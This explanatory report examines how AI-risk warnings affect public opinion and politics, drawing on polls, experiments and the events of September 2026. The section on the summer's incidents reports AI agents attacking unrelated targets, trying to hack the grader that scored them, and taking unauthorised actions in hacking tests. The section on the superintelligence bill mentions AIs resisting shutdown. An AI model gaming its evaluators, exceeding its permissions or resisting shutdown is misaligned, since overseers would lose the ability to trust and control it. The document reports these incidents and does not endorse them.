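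Members of the research team suggested in Resilience that people who think everyone is doomed may post about it online and do nothing else. Despair could explain part of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it, since several of the other interventions also reduced tree planting. Some participants may just have grown tired of the survey after doing another exercise first.

Tree planting is also a questionable guide to political behaviour, because someone who skips a tedious online task might still vote for a candidate who promises climate laws. The researchers seem to recognise this, since they went on to study what encourages climate advocacy, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). For people still unsure about climate change, Vlasceanu recommended talking about local consequences, the effect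 on their children within a couple of decades and the usefulness of collective action.

The loss of support among sceptics may matter more for AI, because safety rules need votes in Congress from politicians whose supporters disagree about the danger. No comparable experiment has measured effort after an AI warning, and AI has no settled group of sceptics like the one around climate change. The finding is a good reason to report sceptics' results separately in tests of AI messages, because an average could hide a loss among them.

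### Does distrust of AI companies discredit the warnings?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had little, 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

This distrust has not stopped people from worrying. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards. Combined with the share who distrusted the leaders, these totals mean that at least 47% of respondents were both distrustful and concerned, and at least 60% were distrustful and supported the standards. Distrust may even help the case for rules, since people who doubt that companies will behave responsibly have more reason to want outsiders to check.

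People may still discount a warning because of who gives it, as conservatives in Engagious's focus groups seemed to do when they heard AI executives cited. When an executive says a product could kill everyone but keeps building it, people may suspect that the warning is advertising or a bid for favourable rules.

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made an accusation of this kind against Anthropic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had published an essay arguing that some fear of advanced AI was appropriate. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a surge of state AI bills that he thought was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied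 that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main requirements did not apply to developers with annual revenue below $500 million.

Sacks was right that Anthropic stressed the dangers of AI while promoting regulation, which it did openly, but his claim about its motive is much harder to support. Anthropic backed a law that exempted start-ups, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted to burden them. It could still gain from a reputation for safety, or from rules that cost its large rivals more than they cost Anthropic. Evidence of such a gain wouldn't show that its warnings were insincere, because it could believe them and also benefit commercially.

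Whether or not the charge was fair, a signal from a president's adviser could give Republicans a party reason to dismiss AI warnings. Nyhan thinks false beliefs on other issues persist in this way. Voters showed no sign of this eight months later, when most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey still preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. No one can rule out a smaller effect without comparing people who had and hadn't heard the charge. Few voters probably followed the dispute, but officials did, so the charge is more likely to have influenced them.

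### Why did some people reject the extinction statement?

Rethink Priorities showed 1,101 Americans the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and asked them to explain their views of it. It then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons they gave, and an answer could fall into more than one category.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36% |
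| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The reasons do not include distrust of the people who signed the statement, although several of them ran AI companies. This is some evidence against the idea that people rejected the warning because of who signed it, at least in 2023. But the respondents had read only one sentence, and people are not always aware of why they disagree. Rethink Priorities cautions that the reasons may be rationalisations.

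Much of the disagreement was about the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison was presumably meant to show how serious the risk was, but many respondents objected that AI was nowhere near as dangerous. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others said climate change was more urgent, although the statement had not mentioned it. Respondents younger than the median age were much more likely to say that other problems mattered more (43.3%, against 27.8% of older respondents).

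The comparison may therefore have reduced support for the statement. But everyone saw the same wording, so this isn't yet evidence of backfire. An experiment that removed the comparison for half the respondents would show how many people it put off and how many it persuaded. The experiment would also need to include questions about policy, since someone can think AI is less dangerous than nuclear war and still want safety tests.

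The respondents who said AI was "not yet" a threat may be the easiest to answer. Many saw no need to act because the AI systems they knew were weak. One complained that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not reliably take down a text message. AI systems have improved enormously since then, so this objection is probably much weaker now. Someone who accepts that AI is now powerful may still believe governments could respond in time, and a warning would have to explain why they could not.

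### Do false alarms use up credibility?

One of these respondents recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". The industry has also raised alarms that came to little. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing people would use it to mass-produce false or abusive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of AI warnings still cite the episode, though OpenAI had called the decision a precaution and had not predicted a disaster.

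How much credibility a warning should lose depends on how confident it was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is right or that there is no danger at all. The forecaster says there is a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the forecaster was right falls only slightly:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

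If the forecaster had said 90%, the same five years without a catastrophe would cut a reader's confidence in the forecaster from 0.5 to 0.09. Most public warnings about AI give no date or probability. The 2023 statement called extinction a risk, and the absence of a catastrophe three years later is very little evidence about whether it was correct. People who predict that AI will almost certainly kill everyone by a particular year risk much more of their credibility.

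Ordinary listeners may not make this distinction, and research on tornado warnings gives conflicting evidence about how people react to false alarms. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that, other things equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false alarms, possibly because residents had stopped taking shelter. But when JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States a decade later, the local rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and residents did not have an accurate idea of what that rate was.

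Within an hour of a tornado warning, everyone can also see whether the tornado arrived. AI warnings lack this feedback. If companies fix a dangerous flaw because someone warned about it, the public sees no harm occur, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

American polls do not suggest that people have tired of AI warnings so far. Concern that AI threatens human survival appears to have grown since 2023, despite more than three years of repeated warnings. But AI also became much more capable over that time, which could have raised concern even as people lost trust in those giving the warnings. To detect this, pollsters would need to ask the same people repeatedly how much they trust particular scientists and campaigners, including after a prominent prediction has failed.

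### Do protest and violence turn people against safety rules?

Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a reason to take drastic action. PauseAI, a campaign group, holds lawful demonstrations, while the smaller group Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. The public may judge everyone who warns about AI by the most extreme people who share their fears.

Experiments on other movements support part of this worry. In 2020 Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people read about protesters using either mild tactics or extreme ones, such as vandalism or blocking a motorway. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants consistently supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, because they thought the tactics immoral and identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also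 became less supportive of the cause itself. Participants' earlier views on the issue made little difference, so support fell among sympathisers too.

However, extremists can make other groups in their movement look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in 2022 with 2,772 people, using fictional animal rights and climate organisations. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The two sets of results are compatible if people reduce their support for a group that uses extreme tactics and increase it for one that clearly does not.

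If the same holds for AI, a blockade by Stop AI could hurt Stop AI and help PauseAI, provided that people can tell the two groups apart. The public is less likely to do so than the experiment's participants, who read a description of each group. Most Americans probably could not name any organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and opponents have reason to treat all of them as one movement.

Physical attacks are more serious than blockades, and in 2026 attackers targeted Sam Altman's home. Campaigners who call for lawful regulation are not responsible for an attack just because the attacker shares their fears, but the attacks may have helped opponents of regulation portray people who talk about extinction as dangerous. The experiments suggest that violence would reduce support for any group the public connects with it, but they tested reactions to written descriptions of protest, not to the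 sustained coverage that follows an attack on a famous person.

National polls cannot isolate the effect of the attacks, because too much else happened in AI that year. Large majorities still supported safety standards in September, so any loss of support was too small or too brief to end majority support. The attacks could also have had effects that these polls would miss, such as making scientists more reluctant to speak publicly about extinction or legislators warier of meeting campaigners.

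## What happened after the warnings of September 2026?

In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down, and President Trump called the danger a hoax. By the end of the month two legislators had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Trump had announced a voluntary accord with AI companies.

The warnings seem to have sharply increased public attention to AI for at least a week. There is less evidence that they changed what people believed, and just before the November election voters still ranked the cost of living well above AI. The warnings also provoked organised opposition, although it is unclear how much of the hostility was organised.

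### The incidents of the summer

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious of several incidents that summer in which AI systems did things nobody had asked them to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests of their hacking abilities. Amodei considers those actions similar but less severe.

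Already in July, 1,134 people inside the companies had signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. But on 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

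### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a social media thread he wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff did not grasp the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff did but were racing to build superintelligence first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

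Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed much of what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported this admission the next morning. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were.

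Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, but it is roughly in line with estimates from others in his field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

Coxon's thread had 173 million views by 25 September, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). That figure overstates the number of readers, since one person can account for several views and many people scroll past without reading. Even so, few warnings about AI can have reached so large an audience so quickly.

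In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. He feared that this progress would outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

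This warning is more specific than most public ones about AI, so people can hold Amodei to it. But he wrote that a swarm could become capable of such an attack, not that one would happen. If the internet is still working normally in September 2027, that alone will not show he was wrong.

His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
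- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

In 2023, Amodei had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He stressed that companies would keep training models under his proposal, so it was close to the most popular option in Quinnipiac's poll later that month, which was to slow down rather than stop.

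Several rivals supported him. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk agreed too. Garekar also names Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as supporters. Agreeing committed most of them to little, because the parts of the plan that would slow anyone down depended on governments or other companies.

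Altman appeared to give up more. He said in an interview that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But Nolan had reported three days before the interview appeared that the listing was slipping towards the following year, so the warnings may not have changed OpenAI's plans.

### How opponents replied

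Trump had dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that "negative forces" were talking about things that would not happen, but he also said "we can put guardrails". The next day, in a live phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the danger "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips.

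Trump argued that the United States led China in AI and had to stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed and said that Congress would lose the race if it rushed to regulate. Trump also questioned the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, as he had the year before. This time he said it was seeking rules that would protect its lead over newer companies. Sacks and Trump can't both be right about the main effect of such rules, because rules that would bankrupt the leading companies are a poor way for those companies to shut out rivals. If the rules would protect them instead, it isn't odd that they asked for them.

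Sacks also made a better argument, which was that if unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, the companies should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is fair for a single company, and Anthropic had just adopted the first step of its plan without asking anyone. But a company that slows down alone can lose customers to those that don't. If the companies agree to slow down together, they may break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver.

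Sacks added that the companies wanted to slow down partly because they faced huge legal liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He may well be right, but that motive would not make the warnings less credible, since a company that fears being sued over an attack must think one is possible. His point also suggests that existing law already gives companies some reason to be careful. However, liability works badly for the largest disasters because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

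Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that Huang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played down the danger of runaway AI and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train new models, so Huang had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. Amodei's company also stood to gain or lose from the rules he proposed, though neither man's interests show whether he is right.

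Someone could also believe that Coxon and Amodei are sincerely frightened but mistaken. In his forecast, Amodei extrapolates from an attack that did little damage, and he assumes that AI systems will gain abilities faster than companies can fix the systems' behaviour and defenders can protect their networks. Someone who doubts either assumption may see no need for a slowdown. A few commentators on the left went further and dismissed the fears as industry hype, a view close to Hanna and Bender's older complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present-day harms.

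Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's account of the danger but not his role in addressing it. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, and that the worst outcomes would come from a race among a few unrestrained companies. He is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. His criticism therefore supports stronger public regulation, whereas Sacks used similar suspicions to argue that companies needed no new rules.

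### Who spread the attacks?

Johnston's article, published in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September, examined posts attacking people who warn about AI. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism (a philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work) a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, the evaluation group that Amodei had named as a possible outside inspector.

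All nine lines of attack were in use before September, and each spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the activity to accounts connected to AI companies, their political allies or the Trump administration. He names three organisations that oppose regulation (Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future) and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which helps to fund such groups. But he also found frequent posts from commentators with no known ties to the industry.

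The article is good evidence that people connected to the industry took part in the attacks on a large scale, but weaker evidence that anyone coordinated the attacks. Opponents of regulation would have had reason to post more in the week when AI risk was in the news, even if none of them had spoken to each other. Johnston also chose the accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all hostile posts came from people with industry ties.

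Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies over safety, so he was writing about his own side's opponents. He acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and that they deserve scepticism too.

Johnston thinks the attacks were working in many ways, and cites the White House sharing a post from a Pentagon account that said America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". That shows the attacks had reached people in power, who were mostly sceptical already. It is weak evidence about voters, many of whom have probably never heard of effective altruism. The warnings did backfire to some extent in the political sense, because they gave opponents of regulation an occasion to organise and people to attack. The polls can partly show whether this also reduced support for safety rules.

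### Did public opinion change?

Quinnipiac University asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which the university described as little changed from March. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls.

This suggests that the warnings did not make Americans much gloomier about AI in general. But the question was about daily life, and people can start to fear losing control of AI without changing what they expect from it at work or school. Quinnipiac's question about human survival will be a better test if the university keeps asking it.

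Two other pollsters found clear increases in worry, but over longer periods. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 and 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports answers to a Gallup question about whether technology could make people's own jobs obsolete.

| Question | Earlier result | 2026 result |
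|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | About the same, in March 2026 | 53%, in September |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, in 2023 | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, in 2023 | 44% |
| Worried that technology could make their job obsolete, workers (Saad) | 20%, in 2025 | 27% |

Some of the worry in the late September polls probably predates the warnings, since events in one week of September cannot explain changes that took one or three years. The same may be true in Britain, where YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the week of the warnings.

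### Did the parties move apart?

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026, a 17-point gap had opened because liberals had become more worried while conservatives had hardly changed. If years of warnings had backfired on conservatives' beliefs about the risk, conservatives as a group would have become less worried, and they did not.

In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Democrats were already much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation in Annenberg's survey that spring. The September poll cannot show whether Trump's attack on the warnings had widened the partisan gap.

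Republicans had not adopted Trump's position on AI a day or two after he called the danger a hoax. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from 15 and 16 September, found that 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, compared with 80% of Democrats. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Another 42% were unsure about his handling of it, which left him plenty of room to persuade them.

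Among all likely voters in that survey, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 52% disapproved, compared with 30% and 47% in the July survey for Puck. Sampling error alone would not normally produce a fall in approval this large, but the surveys may have differed in other ways, and more people were unsure in the later one. Trump's response to the warnings therefore may not explain the whole 11-point fall.

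Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. According to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026), a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on the issue, their only good news in the poll. AP-NORC's poll two weeks later put Democrats two points ahead, within its margin of error.

### Did the rise in salience last until November?

Johnston reports that Blue Rose Research found the salience of AI rose more in one week of September than in the whole past year. If the measurement is right, the warnings raised it more within days than years of earlier campaigning had.

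But AI had ranked 29th of 39 issues in January, so it could rise a long way without getting near the top. By early October, inflation had been the most important issue for four years and its importance had reached a new high, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026). At the end of October, Gallup found that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

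Just before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey in which respondents were far more concerned about the economy and living costs than about AI. It also cited a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Data centres had become a prominent local issue, but people can oppose one because of electricity bills or noise without thinking about catastrophic risk.

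These polls show that AI was not a leading national issue in November, but they do not show whether the September jump had faded, because none of them repeated Blue Rose's measure. AI might have climbed from 29th place to 15th and stayed there, a large and lasting gain that would still leave it far behind inflation. The evidence on expectations of harm ends in September, with Quinnipiac's second poll. Its results were so similar to those from March that there was no clear change that could have lasted or faded.

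### What caused the changes?

Blue Rose's result is the strongest reason to think that something in September affected the public. Salience rose more in one week than it would in a year at the usual rate, so the existing trend cannot account for the rise. The result cannot show which event was responsible. Between 8 and 13 September, Coxon resigned, Hubinger and Marks supported him, Amodei published his essay, Altman and Musk agreed, and Trump, Johnson and Sacks responded. Opponents of the warnings may also have contributed to the rise, since a president who attacks a warning brings it to the attention of people who had missed it.

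The flat result in Quinnipiac's poll is just as hard to interpret. The warnings may have had no effect on what people expected from AI. Or they may have made some people more pessimistic while useful new products or Trump's reassurances made others more optimistic, so that the changes cancelled out in the total.

To isolate the effect of the warnings, researchers would need to know how opinion would have developed without them:

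effect = observed change − change that would have happened anyway

In a survey experiment, the control group shows what people think without the warning. There was no such group in September because the warnings reached the whole country at once, and Britain cannot serve as a comparison because people there heard them too. If a survey happened to be under way on 8 September, researchers could compare people interviewed just before Coxon's thread with people interviewed just after it. That would separate the resignation's effect from the slower trend, provided that the two groups were alike and the researchers looked only at the first few days, before Amodei's essay.

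### The White House accord

Trump responded to the warnings quickly but did not change his approach. By 15 September he was planning to summon AI executives to a meeting. According to a Korean news report, *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (정, 2026), Amodei dined with Trump at the White House on 27 September, and Johnson accepted a need for transparency and oversight but opposed a pause.

On 29 September Trump had lunch with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Afterwards he announced that he and the companies had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. External review resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord did not make it a legal requirement. Trump said the companies "have to self-police", according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). Earlier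 that day he had promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI.

The warnings probably affected the timing of the accord, since the president met the executives less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. They are less likely to have affected its terms, because Trump's June executive order had also made government review voluntary. He made no concession on Amodei's third step either. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reported him saying that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI, although Washington and Beijing opened a dialogue on the subject that month.

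A voluntary accord can also make binding rules less likely, because legislators who want to avoid a vote can point to it as proof that the companies are already acting. But if a company publicly breaks its promise, the accord can help supporters of regulation.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most far-reaching response in Congress came from the left. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Sanders had spoken at a Washington conference on AI legislation on 15 September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A bill of this scope usually takes more than two weeks to draft, so the sponsors had probably started before Coxon resigned.

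The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the United States would seek international agreements to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

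Much depends on the bill's definition of superintelligence, which is broader than usual. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A separate test covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is much easier to meet, and the best models of late 2026 may already come close. Reason magazine made this objection in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

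*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, worked on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Their support makes it harder to argue that only outsiders wanted strict rules, but it did not give the bill a majority. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress, where legislators had failed to agree on much milder measures.

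The bill also went further than most voters wanted. When the AI Policy Institute's June survey and Quinnipiac's September poll offered milder options, only a minority chose a ban or a halt. A bill that required independent testing without a ban would have been closer to majority opinion. Garekar found that congressional leaders in mid-September were saying something should be done but had no firm plans. Other proposals, such as one to address biological and nuclear threats from AI, were still loose ideas.

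The Act had not become law by early December. In November, according to the same Reason article, Casar named a narrower aim, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address Amodei's first concern more directly than the original bill, although Amodei had asked for great caution about such systems, not a ban. Sanders kept to the broader demand, calling again for both a pause and a ban in a Senate speech reported in Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

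The Democrats' victory in November will make it easier to bring such bills to a vote. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Supporters of even the narrower ban will therefore need many Republican votes.

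## Do voters support protection against risks they cannot see?

Voters generally support disaster prevention in polls and ballot measures. They don't seem to reward presidents for it, perhaps because they rarely learn of it. Politicians who prevent an AI catastrophe can therefore expect little credit, even though most people want safety rules. Voters have been more willing to act against AI-related harms they can picture, such as a data centre that might raise their electricity bills.

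### Why is successful prevention hard to reward?

Suppose a safety rule costs companies $100 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $50 billion in damage. The rule's expected benefit is the chance of the accident multiplied by the damage:

0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million a year

The rule is worth five times what it costs. But even without it, an accident would be unlikely in any one presidential term:

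1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039, or about 4%

In 96% of four-year terms, companies would pay $400 million to prevent an accident that was not going to happen. In the other 4%, the rule would prevent an accident, so voters would still see none. A president who repealed the rule would save companies the money and would probably leave office before an accident happened. Without the rule, it would take 69 years for the chance of an accident to pass 50%.

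Supporters of a useless rule can also point to the absence of accidents. If the yearly chance of the accident were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected benefit would be $50 million, half of what the rule costs, and voters would notice no difference. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by much more than a factor of ten, so a voter who doubts a particular rule is not necessarily being short-sighted.

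The year-2000 computer problem is a case of this uncertainty. Many programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. By most estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger. They had some evidence, because countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. But those countries often relied less on computers and could use software that others had repaired.

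Before a vaccine became available in 1963, measles infected millions of Americans each year. Today many parents have never seen a case, so they may worry more about side effects than about the disease. Vaccination is still easier to defend than the year-2000 computer repairs, because researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and outbreaks tend to follow when vaccination rates fall. A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe would be more like the year-2000 repairs, because no one could observe what would have happened without it.

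### Do voters reward disaster preparedness?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters. They combined data for more than 3,000 counties on federal spending, estimated disaster damage and results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. They examined whether the president's party did better in a county that received more of either, allowing for the county's usual voting and for national swings.

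When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Nationally, the party gained about one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect that was not statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out a gain anywhere near as large as the one from relief.

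Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total. The total is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about $3 to $27, but even the lowest figure exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

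Impatience alone does not explain how voters responded, because they did not reward even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They also did not reward relief that went to whole communities, such as money for clearing debris. Only direct payments, mostly to individuals and businesses, won votes. This is discouraging for AI safety rules, because voters receive no direct payment when a company tests its model.

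Presidents did not distribute relief at random, which weakens the study. Counties that had supported the president's party at the previous election received more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for previous votes, but they could not rule out every other reason why a county might both receive more relief and shift its votes towards the president.

### Do voters want prevention but fail to notice it?

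Voters may support prevention even if they do not reward it at elections. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked 2,932 Americans in 2021 whether the government should prioritize preventing disasters or providing relief afterwards. Prevention was the choice of 69%, and relief of 20%. Clear majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Support was similar in a second survey in 2023, when the Covid-19 pandemic was less prominent.

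The researchers also described an imaginary governor running for re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, and in others had declined to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

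These results are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's because the survey told people what the governor had done. Real voters are more likely to hear about relief than about preparedness, because relief follows a disaster that is already in the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this may explain why preparedness wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra could not test the idea because they had no measure of news coverage. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, a study of rural Malawi, Hartmann (2023) proposes another explanation, which is that voters value preparedness when it works but doubt that it will.

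Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research finding that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise prevention work, so voters are less likely to hear about it.

People may be more generous in a survey than with their own taxes, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put to voters in general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums put to voters this way over a similar period. With only eleven cases, that gap is less than one referendum, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster. But preparedness measures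 passed about as often as other proposals, even though some were expensive.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short said that voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it isn't wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. AI safety rules only partly meet these conditions. Voters in both parties support them, but politicians are divided, and there is no agreed estimate of the losses. Everyone also accepts that floods happen, whereas many people doubt that AI could cause extinction.

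### What do disasters change?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws public and political attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and concluded that they lead to different kinds of politics. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the damage was highly visible, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less tangible effects and less concrete political results.

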